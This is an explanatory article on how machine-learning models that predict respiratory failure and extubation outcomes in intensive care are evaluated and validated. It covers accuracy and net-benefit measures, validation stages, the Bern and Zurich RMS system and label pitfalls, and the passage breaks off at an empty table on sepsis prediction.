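# From retrospective accuracy to clinical benefit: validating machine-learning models that predict respiratory events in intensive care

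## What it takes to validate a model that predicts respiratory events

In acute respiratory failure, the lungs no longer take up enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. It is one of the main reasons patients are treated in an intensive care unit (ICU). In the United States, it led to more than 3 million hospital stays in 2017, and over 1 million of those patients needed a mechanical ventilator (Gupta, Pearce and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*).

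Over roughly the past decade, researchers have trained many machine-learning models on hospital records to predict respiratory events, or breathing-related declines, in intensive care patients. These models use a patient's recent measurements to estimate the probability of an event within a set time. The event may be low blood oxygen, a need for more breathing support, the placement of a breathing tube, or a return to the ventilator after the tube has come out.

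Most of these models have been tested only on past patients, whose outcomes were already recorded. Clinical validation tests whether a model also predicts well for current patients and whether giving clinicians the model improves those patients' outcomes, which accurate prediction does not guarantee.

### The patient's path

Breathing support usually begins with ordinary oxygen through soft prongs in the nostrils. If that is not enough, clinicians may turn to high-flow oxygen, which sends heated oxygen through the nose at a much higher rate, or to non-invasive ventilation (NIV), in which a machine delivers pressure through a mask. If these also fail, or the patient is too ill to try them, a clinician places a tube in the windpipe (intubation) and connects it to a ventilator, which does some or all of the work of breathing.

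Weaning is the process of taking a recovering patient off the ventilator. Staff gradually lower the ventilator's support, then run a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT), a short test of whether the patient can breathe without it. If the SBT goes well, they remove the breathing tube (extubation). Some patients then get worse. Extubation failure means a return to the ventilator, or in some studies to any assisted breathing, within a set time, usually 48 to 72 hours.

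Intubating or extubating a patient too early or too late can cause harm. *Can we predict the future of respiratory failure prediction?* (Pearce, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of a panel of specialists in intensive care and medical computing. It cites evidence that patients who are intubated late die more often, and that long ventilation is associated with higher costs, more complications and more deaths. Delayed extubation adds ventilator days that the patient did not need, while extubating too early can lead to a second intubation, often an urgent one, and more time on the ventilator. It is harder to know how many deaths better timing would prevent, because the evidence on late intubation and long ventilation consists of associations, and sicker patients tend to stay on ventilators longer and die more often whatever their doctors decide.

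Clinicians already have simple scores for some of these decisions. The ROX index, for patients on high-flow oxygen, is the blood's oxygen saturation divided by the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas, then by the number of breaths per minute. A patient with a saturation of 92% on 60% oxygen, taking 30 breaths a minute, scores (92 / 0.6) / 30, or about 5.1. After 12 hours of high-flow oxygen, a score above 4.88 indicates a lower risk of intubation and one below 3.85 a higher risk.

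Pearce's panel agreed that clinicians rarely use such scores. One reason is that a score based on fast breathing and low oxygen tends to identify patients who are already failing. The panel wanted more lead time, the interval between a correct alert and the event. After debate, most members settled on 12 to 24 hours as useful, since that is long enough to run tests and try to prevent the decline. Some existing models gave much less warning or produced a new prediction only every four hours.

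### How a model is made from stored records

A developer starts with electronic records, which include vital signs, laboratory results, ventilator settings and sometimes the text of clinical notes. For each patient, the developer picks one or more moments in the stay and gathers the measurements available up to each one. The developer then labels each moment with the recorded outcome the model has to predict, such as "intubated within the next 24 hours." Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels.

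Developers usually split the patients into three sets. They train the model on the training set, as just described, tune it on a second set, and use a test set, kept out of both steps, to measure how well it generalizes. Machine-learning researchers often call the second set the "validation set", although tuning a model does not validate it clinically. To avoid this confusion, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) use the word "evaluation" instead in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*. They also insist that no patient should appear in both the training data and the evaluation data.

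The labels used to train and test these models come from records that hospital staff write to treat patients, so gaps in the records become gaps in the labels. Pearce and colleagues warn that records do not always mark intubation clearly or time it accurately. If the recorded time is a few hours late, a model can seem to predict an intubation that has already happened. The decision to intubate also varies between hospitals, so a model trained at one hospital partly learns that hospital's habits as well as the course of the disease.

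### What the accuracy figures measure

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the figure that papers most often report first. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a random patient who had the event than to a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a meta-analysis that Pearce and colleagues cite, the ROX index had an AUROC of 0.81 for predicting intubation, so it ranked about four in five such pairs correctly.

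The AUROC depends only on ranking, so it leaves out much that matters at the bedside. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) defend it against critics who call it misleading for rare events, but they add that there is no AUROC value above which a model counts as useful. To act on a model, clinicians need a cut-off, a risk at or above which it raises an alert. One can then count right and wrong alerts.

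Suppose a model makes one prediction for each of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom go on to have a respiratory event. At the chosen cut-off, it flags 80% of the patients who have an event and 10% of those who do not.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 80% is the model's sensitivity, the share of real events that it flags (40 of 50). The 90% is its specificity, the share of patients without the event that it does not flag (855 of 950). Only 40 of the 135 alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event, is about 30%. About seven in ten of the alerts that nurses and doctors respond to will therefore be false alarms.

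The PPV is the most relevant figure at the bedside, because at the moment of an alert the clinician does not know whether the patient will have the event. It also depends on how common the event is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had one, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, a PPV of about 7%. A model can therefore keep its AUROC when it moves from very sick patients to a general ward and still overwhelm the staff with false alarms. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is even less useful. It is 89.5% in the first example, where a model that never raised an alert would score 95%.

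A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for ovarian cancer that had an AUROC of 0.91 in new patients but underestimated risk on average; 23% more of the tumours were malignant than it had predicted. Dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a patient with a true risk of 40% would then appear to have a risk of 4%, and a clinician who trusted the prediction would probably not act.

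None of these measures accounts for lead time. An alert five minutes before an intubation and one twelve hours before it both count as true positives, unless the researchers define the label to distinguish them.

### Net benefit

Whether 40 true alerts justify 95 false ones depends on what the clinician does in response and how serious a missed event is. Net benefit expresses this trade-off as a single number. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to net profit, with true positives as income, false positives as expenditure, and an exchange rate that converts one into the other.

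The exchange rate comes from the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which a clinician would want to intervene. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine needless interventions for each one that reaches a patient who will have the event. Put another way, missing an event is nine times as bad as intervening for nothing. With *n* patients and a threshold *p*,

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

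In the first example, if the model's cut-off is also 10%, this gives 0.040 − 0.095 × (0.1 / 0.9), or about 0.029. The unit is true positives per patient, so the model is as useful as one that found 29 of the 50 events among the 1,000 patients and raised no false alerts. The score is meaningful only when compared with the alternatives. At this threshold, the model does better than treating nobody, which scores zero, and better than treating everybody, which catches all 50 events but leads to 950 needless interventions and scores 0.050 − 0.950 × (0.1 / 0.9), or about −0.056.

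A different threshold can reverse this conclusion. If the intervention were so burdensome that clinicians would accept only two false alerts for each true one, the threshold would be one third. The same 135 alerts would then have a net benefit of 0.040 − 0.095 × 0.5, or about −0.008, so ignoring them would be slightly better than acting on them. Researchers therefore usually plot net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, as a decision curve.

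The risk threshold for acting on a prediction should depend on the benefits and harms of the action. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but has a 1% chance of an equally serious side effect, so it is worth giving only to patients whose risk is above 10%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would drop to 5%. After a respiratory alert, an extra visit to the bedside takes little effort and justifies a low threshold, while early intubation does harm of its own and requires a high one. Unless someone has decided what should follow an alert, neither the threshold nor the net benefit calculated from it has a firm basis.

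Even a well-founded decision curve is calculated from stored predictions and outcomes. It assumes that every patient above the threshold gets the intervention and that the intervention works as well as the threshold implies. Researchers can check those assumptions only by studying the tool in use.

### The steps of validation

Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". Researchers can only gather evidence from particular patients in particular places, and what they can learn depends on the kind of test they use.

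| Step | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | The model predicts for held-back patients from the same population as its training data | Did training find patterns that hold for other patients like these? |
| External validation | The finished model predicts for patients from another hospital or database | Do the patterns hold elsewhere? |
| Silent mode | The model runs live on current patients, and clinicians do not see its output | Does it work on data as they arrive? |
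| Early clinician-in-the-loop study | A small group of clinicians see the output while they decide | Can they use it safely, and do they? |
| Comparative trial | Researchers compare care with the tool and care without it | Do treatment and outcomes change? |
| Monitoring after adoption | The hospital keeps checking the model and its use | Does it stay accurate and safe? |

In external validation, a model may perform worse because the second hospital intubates earlier or records types of breathing support differently, even if the patients' lungs are no different. Developers can retrain part of the model on local data or adjust its predicted risks to local event rates, but they then need to test the changed model separately.

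Silent mode exposes problems that don't appear in stored data, such as results that arrive late or not at all and broken links between the record system and the model. Pearce and colleagues recommend it for finding software bugs and counting false alerts before anyone depends on the tool. When clinicians respond to a correct alert and prevent the event, the alert looks false in the data. A silent run avoids this because nobody acts on the output, but for the same reason it cannot show that the tool helps. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues that developers should judge models by patients' outcomes from the start, and it therefore treats silent trials as a way to study a model's behaviour under live conditions before randomized trials.

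Silent trials are loosely conducted. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and colleagues, found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria for a silent evaluation. Nearly all of the 75 reported metrics such as AUROC and PPV, but far fewer checked the model's output against what was happening to the patients in that clinic. No formal guideline exists for such trials (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, wants silent trials to be mandatory before a hospital adopts a tool.

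In the next step, clinicians start using the model's output. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, compare this step to the phase 1 and 2 trials of a new drug, which look at safety and performance before a large phase 3 trial measures efficacy. The evidence is largely about how clinicians behave. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists what researchers can record: whether staff accept or override the output, what they do next, and how much work it adds. Clinicians are study subjects as much as patients are, since an experienced doctor and a new one may use the same alert differently. These studies are usually too small to show whether patients do better, and Vasey and colleagues regard a comparison group as optional at this stage.

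A comparative trial tests whether using the tool improves patients' outcomes, and the strongest design assigns the tool at random. Randomizing individual patients is awkward when the same nurses and doctors look after everyone, because what they learn from alerts about some patients can change how they treat the rest. Cluster randomized trials reduce this problem by assigning whole groups, such as wards or sets of beds. Pearce's panel thought that this design may also suit prediction models because they are meant to change how a system of care works, and not only a mechanism of injury in a single patient. In a stepped-wedge trial, a variant of this design, every unit eventually gets the tool, in random order. A before-and-after study compares outcomes before and after the tool's introduction. It is cheaper but much weaker, because staffing, patients and treatments change over the same months.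 The panel also asked whether a risk score alone can improve outcomes or must come with a specified intervention, which a trial's designers have to answer in advance.

After a hospital adopts a model, patients, equipment and treatment habits change, and the model's accuracy can drift away from what the trial measured. The panel called for continued performance checks. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of work on this stage, found many papers recommending clear ownership, feedback channels and rules for retiring a model, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire the models they run.

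### What authors should report

Separate guidelines cover three parts of this sequence. TRIPOD+AI applies to studies that build a prediction model or measure its performance. Its 27 items include the source of the data, the exact outcome and time horizon, the handling of missing values, any differences between the development and evaluation data, and performance, with confidence intervals, in key patient subgroups.

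DECIDE-AI, the reporting guideline by Vasey and colleagues, is for early studies in live clinical care. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Authors should describe the clinicians who used the tool, their training, how much they used it, how often and why they departed from its advice, and any errors or harm that occurred. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomized trials, including the algorithm's version, how its input data were handled, how people interacted with the system, and an analysis of error cases.

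All three checklists concern what a paper discloses. A weak study can follow its checklist fully, but doing so lets readers see the weakness. Collins and colleagues warn against using their checklist to grade quality.

### How few tools have reached patients

Comparative evidence is scarce across medical AI. HealthDay (2026) reported that Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues analyzed 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Researchers had evaluated three of these devices for clinical effectiveness, and only 2.5% had a link to a registered prospective trial.

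The best count for acute respiratory failure comes from a scoping review by Gupta and colleagues. They searched three medical databases up to 7 January 2025 for studies that used a machine-learning tool in the care of adults with the condition and compared the results with a control group or usual care. The search returned 5,987 citations, and six studies qualified, or about 0.1%. The published figure of "< 0.01%" is too low by at least a factor of ten. The percentage is a poor measure of how many models never reach this kind of test, because the 5,987 citations include duplicates and papers unrelated to testing a model.

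The six studies took place in Taiwan, Italy and the United States, mostly in single hospitals, and each included between 40 and 2,536 patients. Three assigned patients at random, and the other three compared outcomes before and after the tool was introduced. Three of the six reported a statistically significant and clinically meaningful improvement.

Even this overstates the progress of respiratory prediction, because two of the six tools predicted something other than respiratory events. An Italian trial with 40 elderly patients tested a neural network that rated 19 antibiotics for lung infections. It was one of the three trials with positive results: patients treated with the network's help had about nine fewer days of antibiotics and about nine fewer days in hospital. An American trial with 277 patients on long-term ventilation tested a decision aid for relatives, based on the patient's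 predicted risk of death within a year. It found no clear change in how closely relatives and physicians agreed. The other four studies tested tools for weaning patients from the ventilator, and two had positive results. None of the six tested an early warning of respiratory failure in patients not yet intubated.

The reports also lack detail. Gupta and colleagues checked them against the 17 AI-specific items of DECIDE-AI and found that the median study met 3.5. None reported whether the model, software, hardware or users had made errors, so readers cannot tell whether there were no errors or nobody looked for them. Only one described the people who used the tool. Most did not report whether clinicians followed its recommendations, so a null result could mean that the predictions were no help or that staff ignored them.

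The score is somewhat harsh, because a study earned credit for an item only if it met every part, and several of the six studies were published before DECIDE-AI. Randomized trials of AI tools have scored well on their own checklist, CONSORT-AI. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (2024) examined 65 such trials from across medicine and found that the median trial met 90% of the items, though many did not report the version of the algorithm. The two checklists cover different items, so the figures are not directly comparable, but fuller reporting is clearly feasible.

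The eligibility rules determine which studies the count of six leaves out. Gupta and colleagues excluded studies that measured only a model's predictive performance, which removes silent-mode tests and all the retrospective work. They also excluded evaluations in simulated settings, comparisons between models trained on the same data, tools without machine learning, and papers in languages other than English. A bedside study in which clinicians used a tool without a control group did not qualify, even if it revealed a lot about how the tool was used. Because patients had to have acute respiratory failure already, the review could also exclude a trial of an alert for patients who were only at risk of it.

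## The Bern and Zurich respiratory monitoring system: strong results on stored data

Researchers at ETH Zurich and Bern University Hospital have developed a system that warns of respiratory failure in intensive care patients. It also estimates when a patient on a ventilator will be ready for extubation and whether the extubation will fail. Its accuracy figures are good, but they all come from stored records.

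The system grew out of an earlier one that predicted circulatory failure. Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, trained that model on Bern records and devised a method of counting alarms that the group still uses. Hüser, Faltys and colleagues (2021) then presented a respiratory version in a preprint, *Early Prediction of Respiratory Failure in the Intensive Care Unit*, which drew on 62,551 admissions and gave up to 8 hours' warning. The current version, the respiratory monitoring system (RMS), appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in December 2025. In that paper, *RMS*, Hüser, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extended the prediction window to 24 hours and added the extubation models.

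### How the system defines respiratory failure

The definition uses the P/F ratio, which is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood (PaO2), in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), divided by the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas. A healthy person breathing room air, which is 21% oxygen, has a PaO2 of about 100 mmHg and a ratio of about 475. A patient with a PaO2 of 80 mmHg on 50% oxygen has a ratio of 160. Respiratory failure is mild between 200 and 300, moderate between 100 and 200, and severe below 100. RMS predicts moderate or severe failure, a ratio under 200.

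Measuring PaO2 requires a blood sample from an artery, which staff draw only occasionally. Between samples, the system estimates PaO2 from oxygen saturation, which a pulse oximeter, usually a finger clip, measures continuously. Saturation rises with PaO2 along an S-shaped curve. One regression model makes a first estimate from the latest saturation, the results of the last blood sample and the time since each. A second model then corrects this estimate using the errors on up to ten of the patient's earlier samples.

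These estimates are useful but rough. In the 2021 preprint, which used neural networks for this step, Hüser and colleagues reported a median error of 9.2 mmHg, against 10.1 for a standard formula. For a patient on 50% oxygen, an error of 9.2 mmHg changes the P/F ratio by about 18 points, which can misclassify a patient whose ratio is near the threshold of 200.

The record of inhaled oxygen can be missing too. For ventilated patients, the system carries the last recorded value forward for up to 30 minutes. For other patients, it looks for a record of extra oxygen in the past 12 hours and, if it finds none, assumes room air. A gap in the charting could therefore hide a failure. A patient with a PaO2 of 70 mmHg on 40% oxygen has a ratio of 175, but if nobody recorded the oxygen, the system would assume room air and calculate 333.

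The system calculates the ratio of the two estimates every five minutes and smooths the result. A moment counts as respiratory failure if the ratio is below 200 for at least two thirds of the following hour. For patients on a ventilator, the definition usually also requires a minimum pressure at the end of each breath. The system then removes isolated episodes of up to 4 hours and closes short gaps between longer ones.

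By this definition, 43.7% of the patients in the Bern data had respiratory failure at some point. Hüser and colleagues also tried a stricter cut-off of 150, a simpler PaO2 formula and a ratio that uses oxygen saturation instead of PaO2, and the model performed similarly each time. The label depends less on a doctor's judgement than "intubated within 24 hours" does, but it counts a drift in the ratio from 210 to 190 as an event even if nobody at the bedside would.

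### When an alarm fires and how it counts

Every five minutes, RMS estimates the patient's risk of failure in the next 24 hours, unless the patient is already in failure. The model is a large set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. It uses 15 variables, mainly physiological measurements and ventilator settings. It considers their current values, their trends over hours or days, and how often staff measured them.

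If the risk exceeds a chosen cut-off, the system raises an alarm and then stays silent for 4 hours. Without this rule, a patient whose risk remained high could set off 288 alarms a day. If the patient goes into failure and recovers, the system resets and can raise a new alarm 30 minutes after recovery.

The scoring method from Hyland and colleagues counts events and alarms separately. An event counts as caught if the system raised at least one alarm in the window before it, and an alarm counts as correct if an event follows within that window. Sensitivity is the share of events caught. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which is a PPV per alarm instead of per patient.

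Measuring precision per alarm rather than per patient can make a system look better. Suppose one patient sets off alarms at 8:00, 12:00 and 16:00 and develops respiratory failure at 18:00, while another sets off a single alarm and stays well. Three of the four alarms are correct, a precision of 75%, but only one of the two flagged patients developed respiratory failure.

### Results in Bern

The group trained the models on patients admitted from 2008 to 2018 and tested them on 4,401 patients admitted later, in 2018 and 2019. This is a harder test than a random split, because treatment habits can change over time. With the cut-off set to catch 80% of respiratory failures, 45% of alarms were correct. The AUROC was 0.839, and the predicted risks were well calibrated.

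At that setting, the system flagged 65% of failures at least 10 hours ahead. Lowering the cut-off to catch 90% of failures raised this share to 78%. Ten hours is close to the 12 to 24 hours that most of Pearce's panel wanted. Both percentages cover only failures that followed a long enough stable period, so they leave out those that occurred soon after arrival or an earlier episode.

The warning is much longer than in 2021, but the two versions differ in several ways that affect the figures.

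| | 2021 preprint | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction window | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| Silence after an alarm | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| Period used to confirm a failure | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Correct alarms when catching 80% of failures | 40% | 45% |
| Warning time | Median of 3.75 hours from first correct alarm | 65% of failures flagged at least 10 hours ahead |
| Alarms before a failure | 7.4 in the last 8 hours, if detected | 1.5 per patient-day |

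An alarm 15 hours before a failure counted as false under the 8-hour window but counts as correct under the 24-hour one, which makes high precision easier to reach. The longer silencing period makes it harder, because it removes correct repeat alarms shortly before a failure. The rise from 40% to 45% is therefore a poor measure of how much the model itself improved.

A precision of 45% means 11 false alarms for every 9 correct ones. The number of false alarms per day depends on how often stable patients set off alarms. The paper's text reports 1.5 alarms per patient-day before a failure, but for days without a failure it only compares the rate with that of a simpler alarm. If every patient in a 42-bed unit like Bern's set off 1.5 alarms a day, staff would receive 63 alarms, about 35 of them false. The real number is probably lower, because stable patients should set off fewer.

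The simpler alarm goes off when oxygen saturation divided by the inhaled oxygen fraction falls below a fixed value. RMS produced two thirds fewer false alarms than this alarm on days without respiratory failure. It also outperformed a decision tree that used current values such as breathing rate, heart rate and level of consciousness. These are fair comparisons with simple rules, but as the paper acknowledges, these rules are not established standards, and they leave out information a doctor would consider, such as chest images and how hard the patient is working to breathe.

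Precision also varied between patient groups. With the cut-off set separately for each group to catch 80% of failures, precision was 60% for patients admitted with respiratory problems and 55% for those with cardiovascular problems. It was lower for trauma patients and for neurological patients, who made up about a third of the Bern data. Hüser and colleagues point out that doctors often ventilate neurological patients to protect the airway when consciousness is impaired, whether or not their lungs are failing. More data of the same kind would probably not help much, since performance stopped improving once the model was trained on about a quarter of the dataset.

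### What changed for Amsterdam

For external validation, the group applied the Bern model to records from Amsterdam University Medical Center. They used the 6,698 patients whose respiratory measurements were frequent enough and set aside 1,674 of them as a test set. When the model caught 80% of failures in the test set, 38% of its alarms were correct. Retraining on Amsterdam data gave the same 38%, so the Bern model performed about as well as one trained on local data.

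This result depended on leaving medication out of the model. A version that included it did only slightly better in Bern and transferred poorly to Amsterdam. The researchers traced the problem to differences in how the two hospitals used loop diuretics (which remove fluid), heparin (which prevents clots) and the sedative propofol. Ventilator settings also reflect local habits but did not cause the same problem, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They seem to have used the Amsterdam results in deciding to exclude medication. If so, the Amsterdam data were not a fully independent test of the model, and data from a third hospital would provide a better one.

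The 38% also includes a correction. Respiratory failure was not equally common in the two datasets, which affects precision, so the researchers multiplied the number of false alarms in Amsterdam by

*s* = (1 / Bern prevalence − 1) / (1 / Amsterdam prevalence − 1)

In the circulatory study, 3.1% of time points in the Bern data preceded a circulatory failure, compared with 1.8% in an American database. With those figures, the correction formula would count every 100 false alarms as 57. This is a reasonable way to compare how well a model works in two places, but nurses would have to answer all 100. The paper describes the Amsterdam correction as "downscaling" false alarms, which implies that fewer than 38% of the actual alarms there were correct.

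### Extubation readiness and extubation failure

One RMS model predicts whether a ventilated patient who is not yet ready for extubation will become ready within 24 hours, with an AUROC of 0.809. A patient counts as ready when their total score on 13 criteria is below 9 for most of an hour. For example, not breathing spontaneously adds 9 points, needing more than 40% oxygen adds 3, and low blood pressure adds 1. The group chose the limit of 9 by looking at patients' charts over time. The model therefore predicts when a patient will meet this scoring rule, which may not be when that patient would pass an SBT.

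Another model estimates the risk of extubation failure, meaning a second intubation within 48 hours. The Bern data contained 23,861 extubations, of which 11.1% failed. The model's AUROC was 0.865, and its predicted risks closely matched the observed rates. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, was 0.078. Lower is better, and assigning every patient the same 11.1% risk would give a score of about 0.099.

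The model could warn clinicians about the riskiest extubations. With a strict cut-off, 80% of its warnings were correct, but it predicted only 20% of failures. In 1,000 extubations with 111 failures, it would flag about 28 patients, 22 of whom would need another tube, and miss the other 89 failures.

It might also show that some patients could come off the ventilator sooner. In a quarter of the successful extubations that it predicted correctly, the model had been predicting success for at least 3 hours before staff removed the tube. The records do not show why staff waited. They may have been short-staffed or had a reason that nobody wrote down. The researchers could test the model only on patients whom staff extubated, so its accuracy is unknown for those whom doctors chose to keep on the ventilator, where its advice would differ from theirs.

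The extubation model depended more on local practice than the respiratory failure model did. The full version, which used data on sedatives and drugs that raise blood pressure, did badly in Amsterdam. A version without medication data transferred well but was slightly less accurate than the full version in Bern. Hüser and colleagues recommend that each hospital retrain the model on its own data.

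The group also combined the four models to forecast how many ventilators the unit would need 8 to 16 hours later, with an average error of about 0.4 ventilators per 10 beds. They could not test the forecast elsewhere because public ICU datasets scramble admission dates and so do not show which patients were in the unit together.

### What the stored records leave open

An alarm 10 hours before a patient's oxygen falls is of little use if the staff are already worried. Records show when the oxygen fell, but seldom when a nurse or doctor first expected it to. Some of the model's inputs may reflect staff concern, since staff tend to take measurements more often when they are worried about a patient.

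The group has begun to compare the models with clinicians directly. ETH Zurich's *Assessment of Organ Failure Risk Predictions in ICU (AI4ICU-Obs)* registers a study in which Bern clinicians predict organ failure in current patients and researchers later compare their accuracy with that of published models. Its hypothesis was that the treating physician would do about as well as the best model. *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, by Burger, Pasquier and colleagues, reports early results of such a comparison for circulatory and respiratory failure, and the results favour the models. This is encouraging evidence that the predictions contain information clinicians lack, but it does not show that giving clinicians the predictions would change care.

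It is also unclear what staff should do after an alarm. Hüser and colleagues suggest that early warning could let doctors adjust treatment and perhaps avoid intubation. But RMS gives a risk and the variables that contributed most to it, not a diagnosis, and fluid in the lungs and pneumonia need different treatments. The records also cannot show which failures were preventable. Some "false" alarms may have been for patients who would have developed respiratory failure if staff had not treated them in time.

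The paper calls 1.5 alarms per patient-day manageable and unlikely to cause alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to stop responding when alarms are too frequent. No clinician had to respond to these alarms, so the claim is untested. Staff who find that more than half of the alarms are false may start to ignore them, or may order unnecessary blood tests and scans. If staff act on the alarms, for instance by changing ventilator settings earlier, the patterns the model learned from past patients may no longer hold.

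### The planned bedside trial

By late 2026, the group had published no results from using RMS on live patients, whether its output was hidden from clinicians or shown to them. It has registered a cluster randomized trial of a related tool, ETH Zurich's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON (BEACON)*, with a planned 1,962 patients at the Bern hospital. The hospital's two adult ICUs each contain two sub-units. Clinicians in one randomly chosen sub-unit of each ICU will receive BEACON scores, while the other sub-unit provides usual care. The sub-units will swap after a set period, with a two-week gap during which no new patients enter the study.

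Four sub-units are very few for a cluster trial, since chance differences between them could easily distort the result. The swap helps because researchers can compare each sub-unit with itself, but clinicians may still carry over habits they formed while they had the scores.

ETH Zurich listed August 2025 as BEACON's start date and expects to complete the trial in November 2027, but a 2026 copy of the registration still listed it as "not yet enrolling". It is unclear from the registration whether BEACON uses the published RMS models, though Gunnar Rätsch, a senior author of the RMS paper, is a contact for the trial. BEACON also covers circulatory failure and other organ problems, so even a clear benefit would not show how much the respiratory predictions contributed.

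## What clinicians add when a model is built

The Bern group's label for respiratory failure, a blood oxygen ratio, describes the state of the patient's lungs. Many other models predict what a clinician decides to do, such as placing or removing a breathing tube, and they are often accurate. *Machine learning models predicting extubation success in mechanically ventilated patients*, a systematic review of 26 studies, found AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.98, with pooled values of 0.88 for classical machine-learning methods and 0.85 for deep learning.

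A model with an AUROC of 0.88 may still be of little use at the bedside. A useful prediction gives staff information they lack about something they can change, early enough for them to act. Whether a model can do this depends on what its developers choose to predict, which inputs they use and how far ahead they predict. Clinicians can inform these choices because they have relevant knowledge that is missing from stored records.

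### Labels that record a doctor's decision

A team at Northwestern University built a model that estimates, each morning, the probability that a ventilated patient will be successfully extubated by the next day. The data came from 696 patients with known or suspected pneumonia, who spent a total of 9,828 days in intensive care. The model uses 37 measurements, including ventilator settings, laboratory results and scores for sedation and consciousness. It uses only values from midnight to 8 a.m., so that the prediction would be ready for the morning round. The AUROC was 0.87 both on later patients at the same hospital and on 333 patients at a community hospital in the same health system.

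For this work, intensive care physicians checked more than 200 patient charts by hand, and a committee of five settled the doubtful cases. The team also excluded palliative extubations, in which staff take out the breathing tube because a dying patient will receive only comfort care. These can look like successful extubations in raw records because nobody puts the tube back. A developer unaware of the practice could train a model to predict success for patients who are about to die.

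Even after this cleaning, the label records a decision to extubate. The model learned to distinguish the last day before a successful extubation from all the earlier days on the ventilator. An earlier day counts as "not extubated" whether the patient could not breathe alone, was waiting for a procedure, or was ready but nobody tried extubation. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness in the pediatric intensive care* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which physicians extubated only 66% of the children who had passed a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT). The most common reason for waiting was the physician's preference.

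This makes the Northwestern model's early predictions hard to judge. For each stay that ended in a successful extubation, the developers found the first day on which the model had predicted one. Of these first predictions, 63.8% fell within three days of the real extubation. A prediction two days early counts against the model's accuracy, but the patient may have been ready to come off the ventilator then. The developers thought that some of these early predictions marked missed chances to extubate. This cannot be checked from the records, because the patients stayed intubated. About 23% of extubations at the main hospital failed within two days, even though staff had chosen when to extubate, so some earlier extubations based on the model's predictions would presumably have failed too.

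Failed extubations, which the developers left out of the training data, are a better check because their outcome is known. On the day of extubation, the model rated success unlikely for 17 of the 48 patients (35.4%) whose extubation later failed at the main hospital, and for 13 of 27 (48.1%) at the community hospital. These might have been useful warnings, although staff who relied on them would still have extubated 31 of the 48 patients at the main hospital. Their value also depends on how often the model rated success unlikely for patients whose extubation succeeded. If it did so for 35% of them as well, the warning would carry no information. A low probability may only mean that the patient did not resemble the people these doctors usually extubate.

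### Inputs that reveal what staff suspect

The sedation score and the plateau pressure were among the Northwestern model's most influential inputs. Plateau pressure is a measure of pressure in the lungs that staff take by briefly pausing the airflow. In one version of the model, whether ventilator measurements like this one had been recorded at all affected the prediction. Staff usually lighten sedation when preparing to extubate, and they choose when to take extra measurements. The model may therefore be partly detecting that the team is already preparing.

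Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model can predict outcomes from staff behaviour alone. They used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. These list the tests, drugs and procedures each patient received on the first day, but no test results or vital signs. A model trained on these records and basic details such as age predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for the best published model using full medical records. For predicting a long stay, the AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.86. The comparison is loose, since the full-record model came from only two hospitals and had more hours of data per patient. It still suggests that clinicians' own suspicion, expressed in the tests they order, provides much of the information such models use.

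Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite a finding that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count are more likely to be alive three years later than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour. A doctor who orders blood work in the middle of the night is probably worried, and that worry predicts survival better than the test result does. A model that relies on such signals can also mislead. If the doctor suspects a dangerous condition and the test rules it out, the model may still predict a high risk because the doctor ordered the test.

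Researchers can measure the effect by discarding every prediction made after staff began to act. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, did this for a commercial model that many American hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that staff had recognized the illness.

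| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
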